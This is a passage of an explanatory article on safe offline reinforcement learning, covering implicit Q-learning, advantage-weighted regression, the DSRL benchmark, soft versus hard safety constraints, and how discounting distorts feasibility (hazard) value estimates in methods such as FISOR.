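# Safe reinforcement learning from logged data using feasibility estimates and trust regions

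## What does learning a policy from logged data involve?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to control a system, such as a robot or a car, by finding the sequence of decisions that earns the most total reward over time. It ordinarily learns by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the program instead learns from a fixed log of what human operators or earlier controllers did and what happened as a result. It must produce a finished controller from that log without acting in the real system. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give health care as an example. Letting a half-trained program treat patients would be too dangerous, but it can learn from the existing treatment histories of past patients.

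Safe offline reinforcement learning adds a limit on harm that the controller must respect when it runs. The three main approaches are to estimate which states still allow the controller to avoid a violation, to limit how far it may move from the logged behaviour, and to restrict the latent code from which it generates actions. All three use the same few definitions and two algorithms, implicit Q-learning and advantage-weighted regression.

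### States, actions, rewards and costs

The usual formal model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). For a delivery robot crossing a warehouse, the *state* $s$ describes the situation at one moment (position, speed, nearby obstacles), and the *action* $a$ is what the robot does next. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. "Markov" means that the probability of moving to a new state $s'$ depends only on the current state and action. Each step also yields a *reward* $r$, which measures progress on the task, and a *cost* $c$, which measures harm. The cost might be 1 for every step the robot spends in a forbidden zone and 0 otherwise.

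The last two parts of the model are a distribution over starting states and a *discount factor* $\gamma$, slightly below 1. A reward or cost $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as one now. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision a hundred steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one, so discounting understates distant harm.

The *value* of a state is the discounted total that a policy can expect to collect from there:

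$$V_r^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \;\middle|\; \text{start in } s \,\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward that arrives $t$ steps from now. Putting costs in place of rewards gives the *cost value* $V_c^{\pi}(s)$, the discounted harm to expect. The *action value* $Q_r^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same total when the first action is $a$ and the policy takes over afterwards, and $Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)$ is its cost version. Action values obey a recursion, the Bellman equation, on which nearly all the algorithms rely:

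$$Q_r^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[V_r^{\pi}(s')\right]$$

The *advantage* $A_r^{\pi}(s,a) = Q_r^{\pi}(s,a) - V_r^{\pi}(s)$ compares an action with the policy's average from the same state. A positive reward advantage means the action is better than average. The cost advantage $A_c^{\pi}$ has the same form but measures harm, so a positive value means the action is more harmful than average.

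### The standard problem

The log $\mathcal{D}$ consists of transitions: a state, the action someone took, the reward and cost, and the next state. Some unknown *behaviour policy* $\pi_\beta$, often a mixture of several controllers, produced it. Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *FAWAC*, and again in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), state the learner's task in the form that most of the field uses:

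$$\max_{\pi}\; V_r^{\pi}(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^{\pi}(s) \le \kappa, \qquad D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta) \le \delta$$

The policy should earn as much reward as possible, keep the expected cost at or below the cost limit $\kappa$, and stay close to the policy that produced the log. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same formulation but averages both the reward and cost values over the starting states, which is a weaker requirement. If two starting states are equally likely and have expected costs of 0 and 1.8, the average of 0.9 satisfies a limit of 1, even though the expected cost exceeds the limit whenever the robot starts in the second state. Both versions constrain an expectation, so they allow some violations. A stricter standard is based on feasibility,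 which is whether any policy can avoid all future violations from a given state.

The closeness condition uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)}$$

This divergence is zero when the two policies agree. Usefully, it penalises a new policy much more for adding actions than for dropping them. Suppose the behaviour policy chose between two actions with equal probability. A new policy that always takes one of them has a divergence of only $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. A new policy that gives any probability to a third action, which the behaviour policy never took, has an infinite divergence, so any finite limit rules it out. In practice the estimated divergence is usually finite, because $\pi_\beta$ isn't known exactly and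 a smooth model fitted to the log usually gives every action some small probability.

### Why errors grow offline

To do better than the log, a learner has to answer what Levine and colleagues call counterfactual queries: what would have happened if the robot had acted otherwise? Q-learning, the classic value-based algorithm, answers such questions constantly. It trains a network $Q$ toward the target

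$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

and the maximum runs over every possible next action, including *out-of-distribution* actions, which the log does not contain for states like $s'$. No data tie down the network's output for those actions. It may come out too low or too high, but the maximum picks the ones that came out too high.

Suppose the robot approaches a forbidden zone and can brake, take a detour, or take a shortcut through the zone. In the log, it brakes half the time, takes the detour the other half, and never takes the shortcut.

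| Action | In the log | True reward value | Estimated reward value | True cost value | Estimated cost value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | half the time | 5 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Detour | half the time | 7 | 7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Shortcut | never | 2 | 9 | 4 | 0.3 |

With a cost limit of 1, the detour is the right choice. A learner that acts on its estimates takes the shortcut because it seems to offer the highest reward at an acceptable cost, but the shortcut actually has the lowest reward and a cost of four times the limit. The error also spreads to earlier steps. Suppose the previous step has a reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$. Its target should be $1 + 0.9 \times 7 = 7.3$, but the learner computes $1 + 0.9 \times 9 = 9.1$. The value of the earlier action is then 1.8 too high, even if the log covers that action well. One step further back, the excess is 1.62.

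In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019) derived a bound on how error accumulates over rounds of updates. The error after each round is at most the new fitting error plus $\gamma$ times the worst error from the previous round. If each round adds a fitting error of $\varepsilon$, the total can reach $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or $100\varepsilon$ when $\gamma = 0.99$. They also trained a standard algorithm on expert data for a simulated running robot. Its value estimates were strongly positive, but the policy's actual returns were negative, and a larger dataset did not close this gap.

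An online learner can correct an overestimate by trying the action, getting a bad result and lowering the estimate. An offline learner never gets that result. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, isolated the effect of this missing feedback with a simulated one-legged hopper. They trained two agents concurrently with the same algorithm and the same stream of data, but only one agent chose the actions that produced the data. The other did much worse in every trial. A third agent, which learned from a million transitions collected by an expert, soon began choosing actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates diverged.

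A learned policy can reach states that are not in the log, as well as choose actions that are not in it. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that has more help than usual, because it is given the correct action for every logged state. If it still errs with probability $\varepsilon$ on such states, the best available bound on its mistakes over $H$ steps grows as $H^2\varepsilon$, because one mistake can lead it to unfamiliar states, where it keeps making mistakes. If the learner can also collect correct actions for the states it visits itself, the bound grows as $H\varepsilon$. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, $H^2\varepsilon$ is 10 mistakes and $H\varepsilon$ is 0.1.

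Errors in value estimates matter more when there is a cost limit. In ordinary offline learning, a small bias in $Q$ often leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, so the behaviour stays the same. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that with a cost limit, a slight underestimate of cost can make the safety penalty vanish, and an overestimate can produce a robot that hardly moves. They saw both failures in the Q-learning methods they tested, sometimes from the same method on different tasks.

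The usual remedy is conservatism, which means treating whatever the log does not cover as bad. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) call this the field's dominant design principle in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They object that it wastes opportunities when a policy will keep learning after deployment. This is a fair point, but it has less force where a single trial may injure someone. Kumar and colleagues object instead to the KL condition. If the behaviour policy acted almost at random, a policy that must stay close to it will also act almost at random, even when the log holds enough information to do well. They would rather restrict the policy to actions in the log and let it choose freely among them.

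### Implicit Q-learning

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, introduced IQL, an algorithm that estimates the value of the best logged action without evaluating unlogged ones. The latent-space method of Koirala and colleagues, the method of Keswani and colleagues, and FAWAC all build on IQL.

A simple way to avoid unlogged actions is to replace the maximum in the Q-learning target by the action that actually came next in the log. This is safe, but it yields the value of the behaviour policy, mediocre habits included. IQL keeps to the logged actions and shifts the estimate from their average toward their best. The tool is the *expectile*, a relative of the mean. The mean of a set of numbers is the value $m$ that minimises the average squared distance to them. An expectile minimises a lopsided version of the same quantity:

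$$L_\tau(u) = \left|\tau - \mathbf{1}(u < 0)\right| u^2, \qquad u = x - m$$

Here $\mathbf{1}(u<0)$ equals 1 when $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise, so numbers above $m$ get weight $\tau$ and numbers below it get weight $1-\tau$. At $\tau = 0.5$ the two weights are equal and $m$ is the mean. As $\tau$ rises toward 1, $m$ moves toward the largest number in the set.

In the warehouse, the logged actions have values 5 and 7 and occur equally often. The minimum is at $m = 5 + 2\tau$, which is 6 at $\tau = 0.5$, 6.4 at $\tau = 0.7$ and 6.8 at $\tau = 0.9$. The false value of 9 for the shortcut does not affect the minimum because the shortcut is not in the log.

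Training alternates between two updates on transitions $(s, a, r, s')$ from the log.

1. Fit the state value $V(s)$ to an upper expectile of the logged action values, by minimising $L_\tau\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)$.
2. Fit the action value $Q(s,a)$ to the target $r + \gamma V(s')$, by minimising the ordinary squared error.

The first update evaluates $Q$ only at pairs $(s,a)$ in the log. The second takes the next state's value from $V(s')$, which does not depend on an action, so the algorithm never estimates the value of an unlogged action.

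The separate network for $V$ also keeps lucky outcomes from inflating the value estimates. An expectile applied directly to the targets would favour high targets whatever their cause, including one from a reckless action that happened to turn out well once. IQL takes the expectile over actions only, and the squared error in the second update averages over chance outcomes. Practical versions train two $Q$ networks and use the lower estimate to further reduce overestimation.

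Kostrikov and colleagues prove that $V$ approaches the value of the best action within the log's support as $\tau$ tends to 1. They also note that the fitting problem gets harder as $\tau$ rises, so $\tau$ must be tuned. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes $\tau = 0.7$ as a balance between exploiting the best observed actions and the noise in finite samples. The balance depends on the log. For example, if the detour made up only a tenth of the logged actions, $\tau = 0.9$ would give a value of 6, the same as the plain average of the balanced log.

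IQL outperforms the other two types of method when it has to combine parts of bad routes into a good one. On six maze tasks for a simulated four-legged robot, most of them with few or no good complete routes in the log, IQL reached a combined score of 378. A method that improves on the behaviour policy in a single step scored 125, and the best earlier multi-step method scored 304. All three scored about the same on nine locomotion tasks, whose logs contain many near-optimal runs.

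The learner also needs cost values for safety. Koirala and colleagues train them with the same two updates but swap the terms in the expectile loss to get $L_\tau\big(V_c(s) - Q_c(s,a)\big)$. This produces a lower expectile, which is roughly the cost of the safest logged action. If the logged costs are 0.2 for braking and 0.6 for the detour, and $\tau = 0.9$, the estimate is 0.24. That is accurate for a robot that nearly always brakes, but a robot that has learned to prefer the detour for its reward will incur a cost closer to 0.6. The cost value can therefore understate the cost of the deployed policy.

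### Advantage-weighted regression

IQL ends with values and still needs a policy. Picking the action with the highest $Q$ would bring the shortcut straight back. The usual alternative is advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, developed from earlier work on weighted imitation. The new policy imitates the log but gives more weight to the actions that worked out better:

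$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\lambda}\right) \log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

The *temperature* $\lambda$ sets how picky the imitation is. (Kostrikov and colleagues multiply the advantage by an inverse temperature instead of dividing by $\lambda$, so large numbers in their paper correspond to small ones here.)

The exponential comes from the KL condition. Peng and colleagues start by maximising the expected advantage while the average KL divergence from the logged policy stays below a bound. The standard method of Lagrange multipliers gives the solution

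$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\; \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and $\lambda$ is the multiplier that belongs to the KL bound. Fitting a network to $\pi^*$ then leads to the weighted imitation above. The unknown $\pi_\beta$ drops out of the calculation, because the logged actions are already samples from it.

In the warehouse example, setting $\tau = 0.7$ gives $V = 6.4$, so braking has an advantage of $-1.4$ and the detour has an advantage of $+0.6$. At $\lambda = 1$ their weights are $e^{-1.4} \approx 0.25$ and $e^{0.6} \approx 1.82$, and the new policy takes the detour 88% of the time. This rises to 98% at $\lambda = 0.5$ and falls to 55% at $\lambda = 10$, which is close to the logged behavior. The shortcut has probability zero at every temperature $\lambda$ because its weight is multiplied by $\pi_\beta$,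 which is zero for that action.

Peng and colleagues found that fixing $\lambda$ by hand was enough, and most later work does the same. The KL bound then follows from $\lambda$ and the advantages instead of being chosen directly. In the example, the divergence from the log is about 0.33 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.60 at $\lambda = 0.5$, but the same temperatures would give different divergences with other advantages.

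Exponential weighting magnifies errors in the advantage estimates. At $\lambda = 1$, overestimating an action's advantage by 2 multiplies its weight by more than 7. Keswani and colleagues show that normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ inflate the expected weight by a factor of $\exp(\sigma^2/2\lambda^2)$. With $\sigma = 1$, this factor is 1.6 at $\lambda = 1$ but 90 at $\lambda = 1/3$, the temperature that Kostrikov and colleagues used for locomotion. The formula doesn't account for the clipping that practical versions apply. Kostrikov and colleagues cap the weights at 100, which limits the inflation but loses information, because at $\lambda = 1/3$ every action with an estimated advantage above roughly 1.5 gets the same weight.

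AWR also doesn't guarantee that the finished policy outputs only logged actions. Kostrikov and colleagues represent the policy as a bell curve over continuous actions. If the logged robot sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, the best-fitting curve can be centred on going straight ahead. This problem is one reason later methods use generative models, which can represent left and right without the middle.

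### The DSRL benchmark

Most experiments in the field use DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), which Liu and colleagues released in 2023 with 38 tasks and more than 75,000 logged trajectories. The tasks come from three families of simulators: Safety-Gymnasium, where simulated robots navigate around hazards or run under a speed limit; Bullet-Safety-Gym, which has similar tasks but shorter episodes and different robots, including drones; and MetaDrive, a driving simulator. Policies are scored on return and cost. The *normalised return* is $(R_\pi - R_{\min})/(R_{\max} - R_{\min})$, where $R_\pi$ is the policy's total reward per episode and the other terms are the lowest and highest totals in the task's data. The best logged run may well have broken the safety rules, so even the best safe policy can score below 1. The *normalised cost* is the average undiscounted total cost per episode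 divided by the cost limit $\kappa$, and a policy passes at 1 or below. An average cost of 8 thus scores 0.8 and passes under a limit of 10, but scores 1.6 and fails under a limit of 5. Limits differ between papers. Liu and colleagues average each score over three limits, whereas Keswani and colleagues use 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the other two families. On the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks that Liu and colleagues report, a policy that imitates the whole log has an average normalised return of 0.57 and a normalised cost of 3.35, while one that imitates only the safe episodes has 0.48 and 0.84. Because cost is averaged over episodes, a policy can pass without being safe at every state, as Keswani and colleagues acknowledge.

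## What does it mean for a policy to stay safe?

Suppose a robot runs for 100 episodes under a cost limit of 5. It incurs a cost of 100 in 4 of them and no cost in the rest. Its average cost is 4, so its policy passes the DSRL test with a normalised cost of 0.8. A policy that incurs a cost of 4 in every episode gets the same score. The difference between the two policies hardly matters if cost measures tyre wear, but if a cost of 100 represents a serious collision, the first policy causes one in every 25 episodes.

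Researchers use the word "safe" for at least three requirements:

| Requirement | Formula | Harm it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost limit: expected total cost, averaged over starting states, is at most $\kappa$ | $\mathbb{E}_{s_0}[V_c^{\pi}(s_0)] \le \kappa$ | Rare episodes with very high costs |
| Per-state cost limit: expected future cost is at most $\kappa$ from every state | $V_c^{\pi}(s) \le \kappa$ for every $s$ | Violations that recur indefinitely |
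| No violation: every later step satisfies the safety condition | $h(s_t) \le 0$ for every $t$ | None |

The function $h(s)$ measures how badly a state breaks the safety condition, and it is zero or below when the state is acceptable. For a robot that must stay at least 1 m away from people, $h$ could be 1 m minus the current distance.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced the algorithm FISOR in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*. They call a limit on expected cost a *soft constraint* and a ban on violations at every step a *hard constraint*. They also count a cost limit on each single step as soft, because each step may still break the condition a little. But a rule that no step may have a cost above 2 becomes a hard constraint if $h$ is defined as the cost minus 2, so that part of the classification depends on where zero is set. It matters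 more whether a requirement applies to an average or to every step.

### Limits on average cost

Most safe reinforcement learning research constrains a policy's average cumulative cost. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven formulations and attribute the popularity of this one to its having the same mathematical form as the reward objective. For any weight $\lambda$ on cost, $V_r^{\pi} - \lambda V_c^{\pi}$ is the value of the policy when the reward at each step is $r - \lambda c$, so a standard algorithm can maximise it. The *Lagrangian method* raises $\lambda$ while the policy exceeds its cost limit and lowers it while the policy is below the limit.

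Yu, Ma and colleagues (*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) object that an average spreads the danger of one moment over the whole trajectory. A car has to keep a safe distance from other traffic at all times, but it can keep a large distance on average and still come too close once.

An average limit usefully bounds the chance of a violation only if the limit is very low. Suppose every unsafe step has a cost of 1. The probability that an episode contains at least one unsafe step can't exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, an inequality that Wachi and colleagues use to relate the two kinds of constraint. An undiscounted limit of 0.05 therefore guarantees that at most 5% of episodes contain a violation. A limit of 5 or 10, as in the benchmark tests, gives no useful bound, because a probability can't exceed 1.

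*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a constraint on the same idea. To keep the probability of any violation over $T+1$ steps to at most $\delta$, the designer assigns $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ to each unsafe state and $-\delta/(T+1)$ to each safe one, and requires the expected total to be at most zero. Without discounting, the total is the number of unsafe steps minus $\delta$. The expected number of unsafe steps is then at most $\delta$, and so is the probability of having any. With discounting, that probability can exceed $\delta$ by an amount of order $\delta T(1-\gamma)$, but a slightly stricter constraint compensates for this.

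The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so it can rule out policies that meet the probability target. If the four bad episodes in the opening example each contain 100 unsafe steps, only 4% of episodes include a violation. But the average is 4 unsafe steps per episode, so the policy fails the test for $\delta = 0.05$ by a wide margin.

### A cost limit at every state

FAWAC sets a cost limit at each state instead of limiting the average cost over starting states. Koirala and colleagues call a state temporarily safe if its immediate cost is zero, and persistently safe under a policy if $V_c^{\pi}(s) \le \kappa$. The learned policy must meet this limit from every state in the log where some policy can meet it.

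"Persistent" is a misleading word for this requirement when $\kappa$ is above zero. In their experiments, Koirala and colleagues set $\kappa = 7.32$. Consider a robot that enters a forbidden zone for one step in every 15, at a cost of 1 each time, and take a discount factor of 0.99. Its expected future cost is highest at the moment of entry:

$$1 + 0.99^{15} + 0.99^{30} + \cdots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99^{15}} \approx 7.15$$

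This discounted cost is below the limit of 7.32, so the robot satisfies the limit from every state it visits. Yet it breaks the rule 20 times in 300 steps and never stops breaking it. A single burst of seven violations in a row would also satisfy the limit, with a discounted cost of 6.79. Koirala and colleagues describe their own constraint as soft.

A per-state limit of exactly zero ($\kappa = 0$), however, is equivalent to a ban on violations. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) prove in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the expected future cost from a state is zero if and only if the policy never violates the constraint from there. This holds because costs can't be negative, so they can't cancel each other out. The zero limit is awkward to train with because a neural network's cost estimate is almost never exactly zero, so FISOR uses a different quantity.

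### Feasible and infeasible states

A ban on future violations makes sense only where a policy can obey it. Suppose a car that can brake at 4 m/s² is heading toward a wall 10 m away. Its stopping distance at speed $v$ is $v^2/(2 \times 4)$. At 8 m/s it needs 8 m and can stop in time. At 10 m/s it needs 12.5 m and will hit the wall even under full braking. The car hasn't hit anything yet in either case, so a check for current violations would classify both as safe.

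Yu and colleagues express this difference with two sets. The *safe set* contains every state that satisfies the condition now, $h(s) \le 0$. The *feasible region*, which they call the largest feasible set, contains every state from which at least one policy can satisfy it at all later steps. Both cars are in the safe set, but only the slower one is in the feasible region. Yu and colleagues use "persistent safety" to mean that no later step violates the condition, as does *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026). FISOR uses this requirement as its hard constraint.

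The *hazard value* of a state turns feasibility into a number. It is the worst value of $h$ along the trajectory, under the policy that makes this worst value as small as possible:

$$V_h^*(s) = \min_{\pi} \max_{t} h(s_t)$$

A state is feasible when $V_h^*(s) \le 0$. For the car, let $h$ be minus the distance to the wall, so $h$ is positive beyond the wall. At 8 m/s the best policy stops the car 2 m short of the wall, and the hazard value is −2. At 10 m/s the car would need another 2.5 m to stop, and the hazard value is +2.5. The highest feasible speed at this distance is about 8.9 m/s.

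Each policy also has its own feasible region, which may be smaller. A policy that never brakes harder than 3 m/s² needs 10.7 m to stop from 8 m/s, so it will crash from some states that are feasible for a policy that brakes fully. Yu and colleagues call a policy feasible if its region contains any states, so the label gives little information about where the policy can safely start.

A policy can also lose feasibility quickly. The car at 8 m/s has 2 m to spare, which it covers in a quarter of a second if it doesn't brake. In *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) show this in a simulated emergency-braking task. Their controller plans five steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. Five steps are too few to account for all the later constraints, so the car pursues its objective for too long. By the fourth step it is braking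 as hard as it can, but it can no longer avoid the violation.

Yang and colleagues complain that papers on safe reinforcement learning define feasibility inconsistently, some through cumulative cost and others through conditions on every state. The same state can be feasible under one definition and infeasible under another. Suppose a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the episode. The car at 10 m/s is infeasible under the definition of Yu and colleagues because it is certain to crash. It is feasible under FAWAC's definition with $\kappa = 7.32$ because its expected future cost is at most 1, which is below $\kappa$.

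### The earlier soft-constraint methods

Zheng and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, all safe offline methods before FISOR used soft constraints. Four of these methods still appear as baselines in most comparisons.

BCQ-Lag adds the Lagrangian method to BCQ, which Fujimoto, Meger and Precup designed to keep a policy's actions close to the log. CPQ (2022) treats unlogged actions as unsafe by assigning them high costs, and updates its reward values only from states and actions that it estimates to be safe. COptiDICE (2022) optimizes the stationary distribution, which describes how often a policy visits each state-action pair in the long run, to earn the most reward within the cost limit. The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT, 2023) treats control as sequence prediction. Its network takes a target return and a target cost as inputs and predicts actions to match them.

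CPQ's penalty can make a policy far too cautious on some tasks and leave it unsafe on others. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, CPQ stayed within the cost limit on all nine MetaDrive tasks, but its normalised returns were slightly negative, meaning it earned less reward than the worst run in the log. On CarButton1, a Safety-Gymnasium task with a simulated car, its average cost was 40 times the limit.

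Zheng and colleagues also tested soft-constraint methods with three cost limits in each of three environments. Most of the methods were highly sensitive to the limit, and in some cases a lower limit led to a policy with a higher final cost. They conclude that soft-constraint methods need a limit tuned to each task. FISOR takes no cost limit, and it used one set of hyperparameters for all 26 benchmark tasks.

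A cost limit is supposed to change the policy, so sensitivity to the limit is not a defect by itself. The cases where a stricter limit raised the policy's cost are more damaging, but they may reflect poor training rather than a flaw in the definition. Lagrangian methods train the reward values, the cost values, the policy and the multiplier $\lambda$ together, with each depending on the others, and Zheng and colleagues themselves argue that small errors in one can destabilise the rest. FISOR trains its parts separately, and a soft-constraint method that did the same might respond to the limit as intended.

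### The case for soft constraints

Some harms are cumulative. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. Only the total energy consumption matters here, since no single step is dangerous.

A limit on the *expected* total is a poor fit for a battery, because a car that uses 95% of its charge on an average trip may still run out in heavy traffic. Yu and colleagues instead propose including the remaining budget in the state and treating a negative balance as a violation. The battery then becomes a hard constraint, and a state is feasible if the car can still reach the charger. An average limit is a better fit for harms that add up over many runs, such as a fleet's total emissions, where good days for some vehicles can offset a bad day for another.

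Chance is a more serious problem for hard constraints. If the brakes fail once in 10,000 attempts, no policy can guarantee that the car will stop, and every state in which it needs its brakes is infeasible. Ganai and colleagues consider the yes-or-no definition too conservative and impractical in random environments, because even the best policy could violate the constraint from a large share of states. They replace it with the probability of a later violation. Their objective gives more weight to reward where the safest policy is unlikely to violate the constraint, and more to cost where a violation is likely. The reachability method of Yu and colleagues assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that random disturbances and probabilistic constraints are difficult for FISOR.

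A ban on violations can also reduce reward. Koirala and colleagues compared FAWAC with FISOR on six Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, using cost limits of 10, 20 and 40. The version of FAWAC with a fixed penalty had an average normalised return of 0.59, compared with 0.41 for FISOR, and an average normalised cost of 0.17, compared with 0.04. Both met the cost limits on every task, so an operator who could accept those limits would get about 30% less return by choosing FISOR. The two algorithms also represent and train their policies differently, so the type of constraint may explain only part of the gap.

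FISOR's average cost in this comparison was low but not zero. Zheng and colleagues concede that it still violates the constraint on some tasks. They say this is likely because the policy can reach states that the log doesn't cover and because the hazard values are only estimates learned from limited data.

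## How can a learner tell from logged data which states are still safe?

A log records what past controllers did, but the hazard value of a state depends on what the best possible controller could do from there. If a logged car hit a wall, it may already have been going too fast to stop, or its driver may have braked a second too late. To tell these cases apart, a learner has to combine pieces of different trajectories, such as one car's approach and another's hard braking. FISOR does this with a method from control theory.

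### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* is a method for calculating the states from which a controller can stay safe forever. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its full form as a game in which the controller maximizes safety at the worst moment of the trajectory, while a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, minimizes it. The value of each state in this game solves a differential equation. Engineers who know the system's dynamics can solve the equation numerically on a grid of states, but the grid quickly becomes too large as the number of variables grows. With 50 points per variable, a system with three variables needs 125,000 points and one with ten needs about $10^{17}$.

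FISOR and similar methods leave out the disturbance and replace the grid with a neural network. They also treat time as a series of steps, which turns the differential equation into a recursion. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, give it for systems in which each action has exactly one outcome:

$$Q_h^*(s,a) = \max\{h(s),\, V_h^*(s')\}, \qquad V_h^*(s) = \min_a Q_h^*(s,a)$$

Here the hazard value $Q_h^*(s,a)$ is the worst violation that lies ahead if the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The recursion resembles the Bellman equation for reward, but it takes a maximum instead of a sum because only the worst violation matters.

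For the car approaching a wall 10 m away at 8 m/s, full braking has a hazard value of −2. If the driver waits half a second first, the car covers 4 m and then needs 8 m to stop but has only 6 m left, so waiting has a hazard value of +2. The state's hazard value is the lower of the two, −2, so the state is feasible.

Unfortunately, this recursion can have more than one solution. Suppose the car has parked 2 m from the wall and stays there. Its next state is the same as its present one, so the recursion reads $V = \max\{-2, V\}$. The correct value of −2 satisfies this, but so does 5, and a learner that starts with a false alarm of 5 will never correct it. In technical terms the update is not a *contraction*, meaning that repeated updates do not always bring different estimates closer together. Jaime Fisac and colleagues solved this problem in 2019 by adding a discount factor, and FISOR uses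 their version:

$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\{h(s),\, V_h(s')\}$$

The only solution for the parked car is now −2. Each round of updates multiplies the gap between any two estimates by at most $\gamma$, and the solution approaches the true hazard value as $\gamma$ tends to 1.

### How discounting distorts the hazard value

The DSRL datasets contain costs but no measure of how close a state is to a violation. Zheng and colleagues therefore set $h = -1$ when the cost is zero and $h = 25$ when it is positive. Keswani and colleagues use the same values and update in their method, FOCAL.

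With these numbers the effect of the discount is easy to calculate. At the violation itself the hazard value is 25. One step earlier, if no action can prevent the violation, the update gives $(1-\gamma)(-1) + 25\gamma = -1 + 26\gamma$. Each further step back multiplies the distance from −1 by $\gamma$ again. A state $k$ steps before an unavoidable violation therefore has the value

$$V_h = -1 + 26\gamma^k$$

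The true hazard value is 25 for every $k$, but the discounted value falls as $k$ grows. Once it drops below zero, the learner classifies the state as feasible even though a violation is unavoidable. With FISOR's $\gamma = 0.99$, this happens when $k$ exceeds 324 steps. If violations had $h = 1$ instead of 25, the discounted value would be $-1 + 2\gamma^k$ and the error would begin at 69 steps.

| Steps before an unavoidable violation | Value with $h = 25$ at a violation | Value with $h = 1$ at a violation |
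|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22.51 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 14.73 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 8.52 | −0.27 |
| 300 | 0.28 | −0.90 |
| 400 | −0.53 | −0.96 |

For collisions, 324 steps is usually plenty, but it can be too few for slow hazards. A car 10 m from a wall at 10 m/s will hit it after about 1.4 seconds of full braking. At ten decisions per second, this is 14 steps, and the hazard value is 21.6. By contrast, an electric car might pass its last charger with too little energy to reach the next one and run out of battery ten minutes later. At one decision per second, the violation is 600 steps away when it becomes unavoidable, and the hazard value at that moment is −0.94, almost the same as in a perfectly safe state.

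With exact calculation, discounting can make an unsafe state look safe, but it can't make a safe state look unsafe. Each update replaces the maximum with a weighted average of that maximum and $h(s)$. Because $h(s)$ is never larger than the maximum, the discounted value is never above the true one.

Setting $h = 25$ at violations helps offset the discount, although Zheng and colleagues chose 25 because training worked best when the average predicted hazard value was near zero, which they could check without running the policy. In general, if a violation has $h = M$, the error begins after about $\ln(M+1)/\ln(1/\gamma)$ steps. This range grows only logarithmically with $M$, so raising $M$ from 25 to 250 extends it from 324 steps to about 550. With $M = 25$, raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 extends it to more than 3,200 steps, but each update then removes only a thousandth of the remaining error.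 In a separate experiment on imitating expert drivers in MetaDrive, Zheng and colleagues set $M = 1$ and kept $\gamma = 0.99$, so the range was only 68 steps.

### Finding the safest logged action

The hazard value of the next state is a minimum over all actions, including ones missing from the log. As with reward, a learner that takes this minimum will tend to pick an action whose value is wrong, in this case one that seems safer than it is.

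Zheng and colleagues avoid this with a *reversed expectile*. They fit $V_h(s)$ to the hazard values of the logged actions by minimising

$$L_{\text{rev}}^{\tau}(u) = \left|\tau - \mathbf{1}(u > 0)\right| u^2, \qquad u = Q_h(s,a) - V_h(s)$$

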